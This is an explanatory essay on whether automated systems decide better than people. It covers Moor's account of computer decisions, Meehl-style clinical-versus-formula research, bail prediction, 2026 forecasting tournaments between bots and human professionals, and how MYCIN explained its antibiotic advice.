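# Can computers make better decisions than people? The claim and the objection from unexpected situations

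## What does it mean for a computer to decide better than a person?

Automated decision-making is the use of computers to make decisions that people used to make. Banks use programs to grant or refuse loans, insurers use them to set premiums, and hospitals use them to sort incoming patients by urgency. Some of these programs apply a short list of rules written by a person, while others use rules they derived from large numbers of past cases. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued for decades over whether such machines can decide better than people. They often misunderstand each other because they mean different things by "decide" and "better".

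One side holds that computers can decide more consistently than people, and with better justification. A loan officer who sees the same application on Monday morning and Friday afternoon may give two different answers, and two officers may disagree about it on the same day. A program with a fixed formula gives the same application the same answer every time, and its makers can write the formula down so that others can inspect and correct it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists these benefits in its draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026), which says that automation reduces the variability of human decision-makers and bases decisions on criteria that an organisation can audit. *Human Intuition and Decision-making Systems* goes further and calls machine-aided decisions in complicated situations "demonstrably superior" to unaided human ones, though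 it also credits human intuition with making it possible to design the algorithms.

Humanist critics, also called neo-intuitionists because they put trained intuition above calculation, reply that skilled judgment does not reduce to rules. They say an experienced nurse notices the one fact that changes a case even if nobody listed it beforehand. A machine, they argue, has only what its makers gave it, so it fails in an unexpected situation, meaning a case that differs from the ones it was programmed for or trained on in a way that matters to the decision. The philosopher John Ladd held a moderate version of this view in 1989. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, he thought computers were better suited to control where the work demands fast, accurate processing over long unbroken periods, and people were better suited where surprises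 and accidents are likely. This version concedes much routine work to machines, so both sides could be right about different cases.

### Can a computer decide at all?

Some sceptics say that a computer cannot make decisions at all. The American philosopher James Moor answered them in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) by distinguishing two senses of "decide". In the narrow sense, to decide is to select a course of action, however the selection comes about, as when someone picks a card during a card trick. In the broad sense, deciding also includes looking for possible courses of action, evaluating them, and choosing on the basis of that evaluation. A sceptic can accept that computers decide in the narrow sense, as a tossed coin does, and still deny that they decide in the broad sense.

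Moor's counterexample is a program for playing checkers (draughts) that Arthur Samuel developed at IBM in the 1950s. Nobody could have written it as a complete list of correct moves. As Samuel explained in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, exploring every path through the game would involve perhaps 10^40 choices of moves, and a machine that examined three of them every billionth of a second would need 10^21 centuries. The program instead looked a few moves ahead and gave each resulting position a score. It then worked backwards from those scores to the move in hand, on the assumption that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum:

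score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x measures how the two sides compare on one feature of the board, such as freedom of movement, and each w is that feature's weight.

The program found the weights by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. After each move, Alpha compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score it got by looking ahead from the current one. If the new score was higher, the features that had counted in the earlier position's favour had probably deserved more weight, and Alpha adjusted the weights accordingly. It used 16 features at a time and replaced unimportant ones with others from a reserve of 22. Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost repeatedly, usually three times, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's formula to move it away from poor weights. Samuel reported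 that with eight or ten hours of machine time, a computer could learn in this way to play better than the person who wrote the program.

For Moor this is a clear case of deciding in the broad sense. The computer works out which moves are available, evaluates them with a polynomial and selects one on that basis. A person could use the same polynomial, but much more slowly.

Moor overrated the program's play when he wrote that it had beaten a champion. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the program won one publicised game in 1962 against Robert Nealey, who had not yet won the Connecticut state title and who lost a drawn position through a beginner's error. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship. Samuel himself wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning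 Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the improved program still could not outplay checker masters. These results don't weaken Moor's argument, since a mediocre player makes decisions just as a master does. But one win proves little about skill, and Moor himself wrote that the computer would need a substantial record against a variety of opponents to establish its competence.

Samuel fixed the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good; the program never worked this out for itself. He noted that if the rule were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving its pieces away. Moor thought that people should always make such choices about basic goals and values, but Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that anyone can keep values out of what computers decide.

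Moor also answered two further objections. The first is that deciding has to be conscious. He replied that people choose their clothes with no idea why they chose them, and steer through heavy traffic while thinking about something else. The second is that the people who use computers always make the decisions. Moor thought this confuses the ability to make decisions with the power to make them. Many Americans may have the ability to make presidential decisions, but only one at a time has the power, which comes from an election. People can likewise give a computer the power to decide, and it is still a decision maker even though they are using it.

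The distinction helps clarify a well-known slide from an IBM presentation of the same year, which the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) reproduces. According to the slide, "a computer must never make a management decision" because nobody can hold it accountable. This argument is about power, so it would stand even if the computer were the best manager in the company.

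### What counts as evidence of skill

If computers can decide, the next question is how well they do it. Moor took an empiricist position, which he regarded as common sense. He held that a computer's ability at a given intellectual task is a matter of fact, about which people can gather evidence. For most tasks, the evidence did not yet show whether computers would ever match human beings, and he wrote that "nobody really knows".

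In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, predicted that in the "visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people apply their minds. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher most closely linked with the neo-intuitionist objection, concluded in 1972 that significant further progress was extremely unlikely. Moor thought neither side had the evidence for its prediction. Logic could not settle the question either. Mathematicians have proved that no computer can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, but people seem to have the same limitation, and Moor expected computers to do better on hard instances.

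Results at the time varied sharply from task to task. A program called DENDRAL identified molecular structures from laboratory measurements as well as the best human chemists, but only for certain families of molecules. In most of the rest of chemistry, computers chose hypotheses no better than a novice. A general verdict on computers would have been wrong about one of these areas. It would also have gone out of date, because such findings apply only to the machines tested.

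Moor named two kinds of evidence that a decision maker's performance can supply: the record of its decisions and the justifications it offers for them. Which counts for more depends on the standards that apply. When the standards are clear, an observer can mark every decision, or every series of decisions, as correct or incorrect. In horse race betting, for example, a bettor has a record of wins and losses after enough races. If the bettor routinely picks winners, it hardly matters that they can't explain how, and a good explanation does little to make up for routinely picking losers. In such cases, justifications become important only when the record is missing or nobody trusts it.

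A professor's essay grades, unlike predictions at the racetrack, can't be counted as correct or incorrect. Two competent readers may give the same essay different marks, and nothing that happens afterwards will show which of them was right. Moor called standards like the professor's fuzzy. A colleague can still ask why an essay got a B, then check whether the reasons fit the essay and whether the professor applied them to the next one. Most decisions fall somewhere between the racetrack and essay grading. The fuzzier the standard, the less of a record there is to inspect, and the more the assessment has to rest on justifications.

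A machine could therefore be plainly competent at the first sort of task but impossible to assess at the second, if it had no reasons to give. Moor thought that computers could give reasons, and pointed to MYCIN, a medical program that explained its own advice. *What machines shouldn't do* (2025) argues that people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, and that nobody can tell how good contemporary AI's evaluations are because it cannot supply those considerations. Both positions assume that fuzzy decisions should be judged by the reasons behind them, but they disagree about whether computers can give those reasons.

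A third source of evidence is how the machine works inside. Reading the program helps when it cannot explain its decisions, and can reveal faults that good average performance hides. Moor did not think this essential, because people judge one another competent without looking inside anyone's head.

### Four meanings of "better"

One decision maker can be better than another in at least four ways. It may be more accurate, meaning it is right more often. It may be more consistent, giving the same answer to the same case no matter when it comes up or who presents it. It may justify its decisions better, with reasons that others can examine and dispute. Or its decisions may have better consequences. Writers on both sides confuse these meanings, most often by treating consistency as accuracy.

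An invented loan example shows how much they can differ. A baker asks a bank for £10,000 to buy a second oven. The bank can leave the decision to a loan officer or a scoring program, and it compares the two on 100 similar applications. Suppose it knows that 80 of these applicants would repay and 20 would not. (A real bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its record can be incomplete even when its standard is clear.) The bank earns £1,000 on each repaid loan and loses the full £10,000 on each default.

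| | Program | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts, of the 80 who would repay | 75 | 63 |
| Refuses, of the 20 who would default | 10 | 17 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 85 | 80 |
| Answers that change when the same files come back a month later | 0 | 12 |
| Result for the bank | £25,000 loss | £33,000 profit |

The program is more accurate than the officer and perfectly consistent, but it loses the bank money. The officer makes more mistakes, but they cost the bank less, because the officer accepts three defaulters and the program accepts ten. Applicants who would have repaid fare better with the program, which turns away only five of them, while the officer turns away 17. Anyone who claims that one decision-maker has "better consequences" therefore has to specify for whom, and how much each kind of error matters.

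Consistency alone does not make decisions good. A program that refused everybody would always give the same answer, and it would be right 20 times in 100. Statisticians call the average error in a set of judgments bias and the unwanted scatter noise, so this program has no noise but a lot of bias. *Human Intuition and Decision-making Systems* describes computers as "consistent and unbiased", but a fixed formula guarantees only consistency. The ICO warns that systems can reproduce or even amplify the inequalities in their training data.

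Decisions can also differ in how well they are justified. Suppose the program and the officer both correctly refuse the baker a loan. The program reports a score of 540, below the bank's minimum of 600. The officer explains that the bakery's largest customer is about to close. The baker can respond to the officer's reason, perhaps with a signed contract from a new customer, but has no way to argue with the score. A program could just as easily list the items that lowered the score, while the officer had only a bad feeling to report.

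A case close to the first version reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it would not disclose the factors behind the score or their weights because it regarded them as trade secrets.

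### Advice, decisions and the source of the rules

SCHUFA also argued in its defence that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. It claimed to offer decision support, in which a computer recommends or supplies a judgment and a person decides. An automated decision takes effect without a person choosing case by case.

According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held that producing a score with such a determining role is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law. Otherwise, it reasoned, companies could escape the rules by having an agency calculate the score and a bank formally decide on the loan. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that this result was far from obvious and that the CJEU relied on the German court's description to reach it. An agency whose customers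 often went against its scores would have had a stronger case that the scores were not decisions.

UK law treats a decision as the computer's if there was no "meaningful human involvement". Under the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should review the case while the outcome can still change, have the authority to change it, and understand the system's limitations. Occasional spot checks do not count, and neither does having designed the system. For example, a manager who reviews data from a clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness has made the decision, but if an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift, the algorithm has made it. The distinction also matters when reading the evidence, because an experiment that compares a program with a doctor does not measure how well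 a doctor does with the program's advice.

The last distinction is where a program's rules come from. A shop may decide in advance which payment cards it takes, and the ICO would say that a till rejecting other cards is carrying out a human decision. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) likewise exclude systems that run only on rules "defined solely by natural persons". In a system that learns from data, people supply examples and an objective, and a training procedure derives the rule. A spam filter, for example, learns from emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam. The Commission also counts expert systems as AI. These draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists have encoded by hand, as early programs for medical diagnosis did. Samuel's program was a mixture, since he chose the goal and the list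 of features, and the program found the weights.

Learning can weaken the claim that computers are consistent. Some systems keep learning after release, so the same input may produce one answer in March and another in June.

Learning also changes what proponents of the neo-intuitionist objection have to show. Their complaint that a machine fails in situations nobody programmed it for is almost literally true of hand-written rules, because a programmer had to think of each type of case beforehand. But a spam filter that learns is built to sort emails its makers never saw. It may misclassify a new kind of spam that lacks the features that marked the old kind, but it will still put that email in one folder or the other.

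## Do computers decide better than experts in familiar, repeated cases?

Most emails a spam filter sorts are like the ones it learned from, and much professional judgment is repetitive in the same way. Psychiatrists predict which patients will come back to hospital, and admissions officers predict which applicants will get good grades. Both judge many similar cases, and the outcomes eventually become known. If computers have an advantage over experts anywhere, it should show up in work like this, and psychologists have looked for it there since the 1950s.

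### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl published the review that set off much of this research. It covered about 20 studies that compared a human judge's predictions with those of a simple statistical formula, for outcomes such as success in education, relapse and violence. The judge was usually a clinical psychologist. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the formulas were more accurate in almost every study. Their agreement carries some weight because Kahneman made his career studying errors of judgment, while Klein made his studying skilled experts such as fire commanders.

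The clinicians had an advantage in this comparison, because the formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl reached a similar conclusion from a larger body of research, in which formulas almost always equalled or beat human judgment.

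Meehl attributed the clinicians' weaker results partly to neglect of the base rate, the frequency of an outcome in the whole group. Suppose 5% of patients at a clinic become violent. A clinician who meets an angry patient may put the risk at 50%, because the patient matches the clinician's idea of a violent person. A formula fitted to past cases starts from 5% and raises the estimate only as much as those cases justify.

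Later research found many more cases in which formulas and clinicians did equally well. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas did better in 63, clinicians in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Their lead was especially large in predicting college grades, suicide attempts and the length of psychiatric hospital stays, and in diagnosing throat infections and gut disorders.

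Formulas were only about as accurate as clinicians in nearly half of the studies, so they did not usually beat them. Equal accuracy is still a good result for a formula, because it costs almost nothing to apply once it exists. Clinicians were more accurate in only 8 of the 136 studies.

### Why consistency helps

Kahneman and Klein call inconsistency a major weakness of informal judgment, and a short calculation shows how much harm it can do.

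Imagine a psychiatrist who estimates, many times over and with no memory of earlier answers, how long one patient will stay in hospital. Each estimate has an error e, which is the estimate minus the true length of stay. The average of these errors is the bias, b. Every error is then the bias plus some deviation d, and the deviations average zero. Squaring the error gives:

e² = (b + d)² = b² + 2bd + d²

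Now average this over all the estimates. The term b² stays as it is. The term 2bd disappears, because d averages zero. The average of d² is the square of the noise, if noise means the standard deviation of the errors. Therefore:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the patient will stay 20 days. The psychiatrist predicts 27 half the time and 17 the other half, so the errors are +7 and −3. The bias is 2 and the noise is 5, which makes the mean squared error 4 + 25 = 29. A formula that always predicts 23 has a bias of 3 and no noise, so its mean squared error is 9. The psychiatrist's average prediction, 22, is closer to the truth than the formula's, but the hospital gets either 17, which is off by 3 days like the formula's prediction, or 27, which is off by 7.

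By the same equation, the psychiatrist would do better than the formula, despite the noise, if the formula's bias were above 5.4 (the square root of 29). A formula that always gives the same answer for the same patient may also be wrong by different amounts on different patients, and those errors count in full.

Averaging several people's estimates also reduces noise. If n psychiatrists share a bias of 2 and their deviations are independent, the mean squared error of their average is 4 + 25/n. Five psychiatrists would match the formula and six would beat it, but few hospitals can spare six for one estimate.

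### A model of the judge

If noise harms expert judgment this much, a formula that copies an expert's habits without the noise should predict better than the expert. Goldberg tested this on a real diagnostic problem in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). As Kahneman and Klein describe it, 29 clinicians judged from personality test profiles whether patients in a pool of 861 were psychotic or neurotic. The patients already had independent diagnoses against which the judgments could be checked.

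Each profile consisted of 11 scores. Goldberg used multiple regression, a standard method of fitting weights to data, to estimate how much each clinician relied on each score. This produced a statistical imitation of each clinician, with weights based on that clinician's judgments rather than on the correct diagnoses. On a new set of cases, the imitations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

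It seems odd that a copy could beat the original, but the algebra is simple. Write the clinician's judgment as J = M + r, where M is the weighted sum that the model captures and r is everything else. Suppose r has no relation to M or to the true answer Y. Then:

correlation of J with Y = (correlation of M with Y) × (spread of M ÷ spread of J)

The clinician's judgments vary more than the model's because they include r, so the last fraction is less than one. If the standard deviation is 4 for M and 3 for r, it is 5 for J, since 4² + 3² = 5². If the model then correlates 0.50 with the truth, the clinician correlates only 0.40 with it.

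The argument depends on the assumption about r. It contains the effects of the clinician's tiredness and mood, but also any insight that a weighted sum cannot express, such as an informative combination of scores or a rare fact, like Meehl's broken leg, that overturns the usual prediction. If r held enough insight, the clinician would predict better than the weighted sum. Goldberg's result bears on the neo-intuitionist objection because r would include any skilled intuition. In these cases, the noise outweighed any such intuition. However, the clinicians were reading test profiles, which gave them little opportunity to notice anything unusual about a patient.

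Kahneman and Klein cite a later meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), which strongly supported the effect across many kinds of judgment. It attributed much of the algorithms' advantage to their consistency.

### Formulas with crude weights

A model that imitates a clinician still draws on the clinician's expertise. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), argued that linear models can predict well even when their weights are chosen crudely. He called a model "proper" if its weights are the ones that best predict the outcome, and "improper" if they are set in a cruder way, for instance by making them all equal.

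*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells the best-known example, a formula for predicting marital happiness. It subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, and later small studies reached the same conclusion. Dawes conceded that this was "not very profound, psychologically or statistically", but it interested him that such a crude formula could predict something so important.

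Crude weights work because different sensible weights give very similar answers. Take two test scores, x₁ and x₂, in standard units, with a correlation of 0.3 between them. Suppose the best formula for predicting exam results is 2x₁ + x₂, but a lazy admissions officer uses x₁ + x₂. The correlation between the two totals is:

(3 + 3 × 0.3) ÷ √[(2 + 2 × 0.3)(5 + 4 × 0.3)] = 3.9 ÷ 4.02 ≈ 0.97

The two formulas will put the applicants in almost the same order. But if the officer gets a sign wrong and uses x₁ − x₂, the correlation drops to about 0.24. Which facts the formula counts, and whether each counts for or against, matters far more than the exact weights. People who know the field usually make those choices, just as Samuel decided that a checkers program should count having more pieces than its opponent as an advantage. So when a crude formula succeeds, part of the credit belongs to the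 people who chose what it counts.

Precise weights can even make predictions worse. A formula fitted to a few hundred cases captures coincidences in those cases along with the real pattern, and the coincidences won't recur. *Psychological AI* recommends giving up some precision by selecting a few features, fitting weights to them, and then rounding the weights.

### Where experts hold their own

Kahneman and Klein don't take these findings as proof that experts are incompetent. They note that the studies in Meehl's tradition mostly covered noisy or highly complex situations, in which the formulas were often wrong too. They know of no clear case in which clinicians missed a strong clue that a formula picked up. People generally find strong clues if they have enough experience and quick, accurate feedback. Formulas do better when the clues are weak, because statistics can detect a faint pattern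 and a program then applies it every time.

Computers also do better than people at the opposite extreme, where the work is so predictable that people make mistakes only when their attention lapses. Kahneman and Klein give the example of automatic transport systems at airports.

Between these extremes, experts can be very good. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers questioned them about particular incidents and found cues that had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A formula built from the published cues would have left these out, at least until someone interviewed the nurses.

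The psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by whether their experienced members show skill. He found it among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, but not among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers and court judges. Nurses and physicians appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some parts of their work and poor at others. Clinical psychologists supplied most of the human predictions in Meehl's review, so its result may not apply to professions that get better feedback.

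An expert's confidence does not show which kind of skill the expert has. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and after each interview he was convinced that he could tell how the candidate would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt the same conviction. Kahneman called this the illusion of validity.

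A formula is worth building only when its makers have the right list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and enough use for the formula to justify its cost. Conditions must also be unlikely to change in ways that make it obsolete. Personal loans meet these requirements fairly well. Kahneman and Klein call replacing loan officers with formulas an "unequivocal improvement", because decisions became faster, cheaper and less subject to the officers' prejudices about race and gender.

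### Bail, and the outcomes nobody sees

Bail decisions also seem well suited to a formula. American judges make millions of them a year, and each depends on predicting what a defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning program on past cases to make these predictions, then simulated what would have happened if judges had followed its ranking of defendants by risk.

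In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or the jailing rate fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These figures count a missed court date as a crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the same policy could also reduce racial disparities.

These numbers are hard to obtain because researchers can see what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. If the program would release someone the judge jailed, researchers have no outcome to check that decision against.

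A program that learns only from released defendants can badly underestimate risk. In an invented example, 100 defendants have identical files. The judge notices that 40 of them are drunk or threatening in court, and jails them. The other 60 go free, and 6 of them commit a crime. A program that learns from those 60 will estimate the risk for this sort of file at 10%. But if 20 of the 40 in jail would also have offended, the true risk is 26%. Releasing all 100 would lead to 26 offenders rather than the predicted 10.

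Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this in several ways, one of which relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. This assignment gives strict and lenient judges similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 70. Researchers can take the 90 whom the lenient judges released, whose behaviour they know, and have the program pick the 20 riskiest to jail. They can then compare the remaining 70 with the 70 whom the strict judges released. Because the program only jails people whom lenient judges released, the researchers know the outcome for everyone it leaves free.

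That resolves much of the statistical difficulty, but the study is still a simulation, and no judge used the program. Judges may also care about things that a forecast of crime leaves out, so the researchers checked violent crime and racial disparities separately.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) found another problem with selective labels in bail data from New York City. They showed that an algorithm discriminates when its inputs differ systematically by race among people who would behave the same way if released. Leaving race out of the data therefore does not guarantee fair treatment, and the same concern applies to automated loan decisions. When they measured and removed these differences in the inputs, the discrimination disappeared. The corrected predictions were also more accurate because they accounted for unobserved outcomes.

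Not every program used in courts is this good. COMPAS, a commercial tool for assessing defendants, uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, and US courts have consulted it for more than a million people. Despite using so many variables, it predicts no more accurately than low-paid online workers with little or no experience with the task, according to *Psychological AI*. The bail simulation tested a different program against judges, so the two findings don't contradict each other. But a court that buys a risk tool can't assume that it will perform as well as the one in the simulation.

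### Forecasting in 2026

These formulas all worked from a prepared table of facts. Programs built on language models (systems trained on large amounts of text) can now search for their own facts and answer questions in ordinary words. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular tournaments that compare such programs, or bots, with ten of its professional forecasters, the Pros. Each question is new, but the types of question recur. One question in spring 2026 was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

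Goldberg's clinicians and their models worked from the same information, but the bots and the Pros did not. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying, but the bots could gather news. The winning bot, GreeneiBot2, ran several news and web searches in parallel before forecasting. The tournament therefore tests the ability to find information as well as to weigh it.

For the main comparison, Metaculus combined the ten best bots' forecasts into one team forecast and the ten Pros' forecasts into another. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

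| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The large advantage that humans had in mid-2025 was gone within a year. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) has the latest result, a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. If the teams were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 93% of the time. This does not prove that the teams are equally skilled. The spring tournament had only 99 shared questions, and its results were consistent with anything from a Pro lead of nearly five points to a bot lead of more than two.

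The two teams' spring totals were similar even though the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots scored higher than the Pros on numerical questions and lower on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but Metaculus warns that there were too few questions of each type to support firm conclusions.

Comparisons of individuals favour people more than comparisons of teams do. In the summer, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A company that could hire one of the best human forecasters might still prefer that person to any one bot, even though the teams were level.

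A second comparison comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI systems against superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, puts the best AI systems about level with them. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, not at the same time as the AI systems.

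Critics have also questioned what ForecastBench measures. Some of its questions come from forecasting platforms that publish a price or probability, and the forecasters were shown it. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price, and that none demonstrably beat it. Copying the price would have outscored most of them, so a high score on these questions is weak evidence of independent judgment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some questions presented as being about world events, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be settled from a sports database. Good Judgment is a forecasting firm with a commercial interest in this debate, but readers can check its objection against the questions themselves.

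None of this makes the distant future predictable. In Philip Tetlock's long study, political and economic experts forecast long-term events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein, who cite the study, concluded that the task itself was impossible. The Metaculus questions, by contrast, resolved within months.

### Shared errors and changing answers

One advantage of inconsistent judgment is that different people make different mistakes. If a loan officer refuses a baker on a bad afternoon, the baker can try another bank. But if every bank buys its credit scores from the same agency, they may all refuse the baker.

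In the hospital example, if psychiatrists have a shared bias of 2 and independent noise of 5, the average of 100 psychiatrists' estimates has a mean squared error of 4.25, compared with 29 for a single psychiatrist. But a hundred hospitals that use the same formula all overestimate the patient's stay by three days, so averaging their answers doesn't correct the error.

Language models from different companies behaved less like the psychiatrists than might be expected. When leading models predicted the results of a football tournament from prepared briefings, they agreed with one another far more often than they were right, and taking a majority vote did not improve the predictions. That agreement would not be alarming by itself, because sensible forecasters tend to pick the favourite, and favourites sometimes lose. But the models also shared two faults, predicting too few draws and too few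 goals.

Adding more bots did not help at Metaculus either. The ten best bots of summer 2026 nearly matched the Pros, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Much of that drop probably comes from weak bots diluting strong ones. Still, averaging hundreds of forecasts should have cancelled out most of the error, even with weak bots included, if the bots' errors had been independent and centred on the truth.

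Language models can also lack the consistency that gave the older formulas much of their advantage. A loan formula takes in numbers for income and debt, so the wording of the applicant's covering letter doesn't affect the result. But rewording a question may change a language model's answer, because the wording is part of its input. Even identical wording can produce different answers, because these systems normally choose each word partly at random.

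People who build forecasting bots plan for this inconsistency. GreeneiBot2 combines the results of several runs, according to its maker, and the highest-ranked bot with public code takes the median of several models' answers. To compare the underlying models, Metaculus gave all 65 of its own bots the same prompt, so that differences in wording would not affect the ranking. A bank or hospital that uses a language model would have to take similar precautions before it could claim the consistency of a fixed formula. Combining repeated runs would reduce random variation, but not any error the runs share.

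## Can a computer justify its decisions?

People can come to trust a forecasting bot on its record alone, because the answers to its questions eventually become known. Many other decisions are never clearly shown to be right or wrong, so people have to judge them by the reasons behind them. Even when there is a record, a patient or a refused borrower may want a reason rather than a success rate. Those who think computers make better decisions than people often claim that computers are also better at justifying them. In the 1970s, the best support for this claim came from MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University built to advise doctors on antibiotics.

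### How MYCIN explained itself

Doctors often have to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the organism causing an infection. MYCIN prompted the doctor for information about the patient and the test results, identified the likely organisms, and recommended drugs. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules from specialists. According to Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, it had 200 rules at first and almost 500 by 1978.

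Under Rule 060, for example, if the organism is *Bacteroides*, the program should choose from five drugs, ranked by the numbers in parentheses: clindamycin (0.99), chloramphenicol (0.99), erythromycin (0.57), tetracycline (0.28) and carbenicillin (0.27). Other rules could shorten the list. Rule 145 excluded clindamycin and erythromycin for patients with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, so chloramphenicol would rank first for them.

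MYCIN worked backwards from the decision it had to make. To choose a drug, it first had to identify the organism, so it looked for rules that could do that. It then checked the conditions in those rules the same way, and if no rule could settle a condition, it prompted the doctor for the answer.

A doctor using MYCIN could reply to any of its questions by typing WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, the program answered that the information would help determine the organism's category. It listed three facts already established about the organism, including its rod shape, and then printed the rest of Rule 037. Under that rule, if the infection was not caught in hospital, an organism with these features probably belongs to the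 Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. The program gave this conclusion a certainty of 0.8, on a scale from −1 to +1.

If the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN showed the next step in the chain, which was that the category would help to identify the organism. The doctor could also type HOW to see where a fact had come from. For one laboratory result, MYCIN displayed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

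The explanations were easy to produce because the programmers had built every rule from about 60 standard parts, each with an English template. MYCIN kept a record of the rules it tried and answered questions by translating the relevant ones into English. If a doctor asked which drugs it would consider for an organism, it answered from the same rules it used to prescribe. Its stated reasons therefore could not differ from its real ones, as they can when a person explains a decision from memory.

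### What the rules left out

The explanations left out the reasons for the rules. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes an attempt to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight, because the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The program didn't contain that reason, so a student who asked why tetracycline was wrong for a six-year-old could learn only that there was a rule against it.

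Clancey also found that the certainty numbers in rules about causes of disease generally combined two judgments, how likely a diagnosis was and how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. A doctor who read 0.8 as a probability would have misunderstood it, and the program could not separate the two judgments.

Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first.

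MYCIN could thus report how it had reached a conclusion, but not why its rules were right. A doctor could still use the report to spot a bad rule, or a good one that did not suit the patient. Clancey also pointed out that every explanation leaves something unexplained. Explaining the tetracycline rule leads to chemical bonding within a few steps, but most people are satisfied once they learn that the drug discolours children's teeth.

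### Did specialists accept the advice?

Moor cited a preliminary evaluation in which experts accepted 75% of MYCIN's treatment recommendations. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes two early studies with similar results, each using 15 patients with bacteria in the blood. The assessors knew they were judging a computer and may have been stricter with it than with a human consultant. The developers also did not know how high a score was possible, because specialists disagreed about treatment.

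A third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, dealt with both problems. It collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult cases of meningitis. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had received, and the others came from seven Stanford doctors and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

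| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which most specialists accepted the prescription, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 |
| Junior hospital doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 |

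No human prescriber scored higher than MYCIN's 65%. Neither MYCIN nor the doctors who had treated the patients ever failed to cover a treatable infection, but the doctors tended to prescribe several broad-acting drugs at once. In six of the ten cases, they gave two or three drugs when one or none would have been enough.

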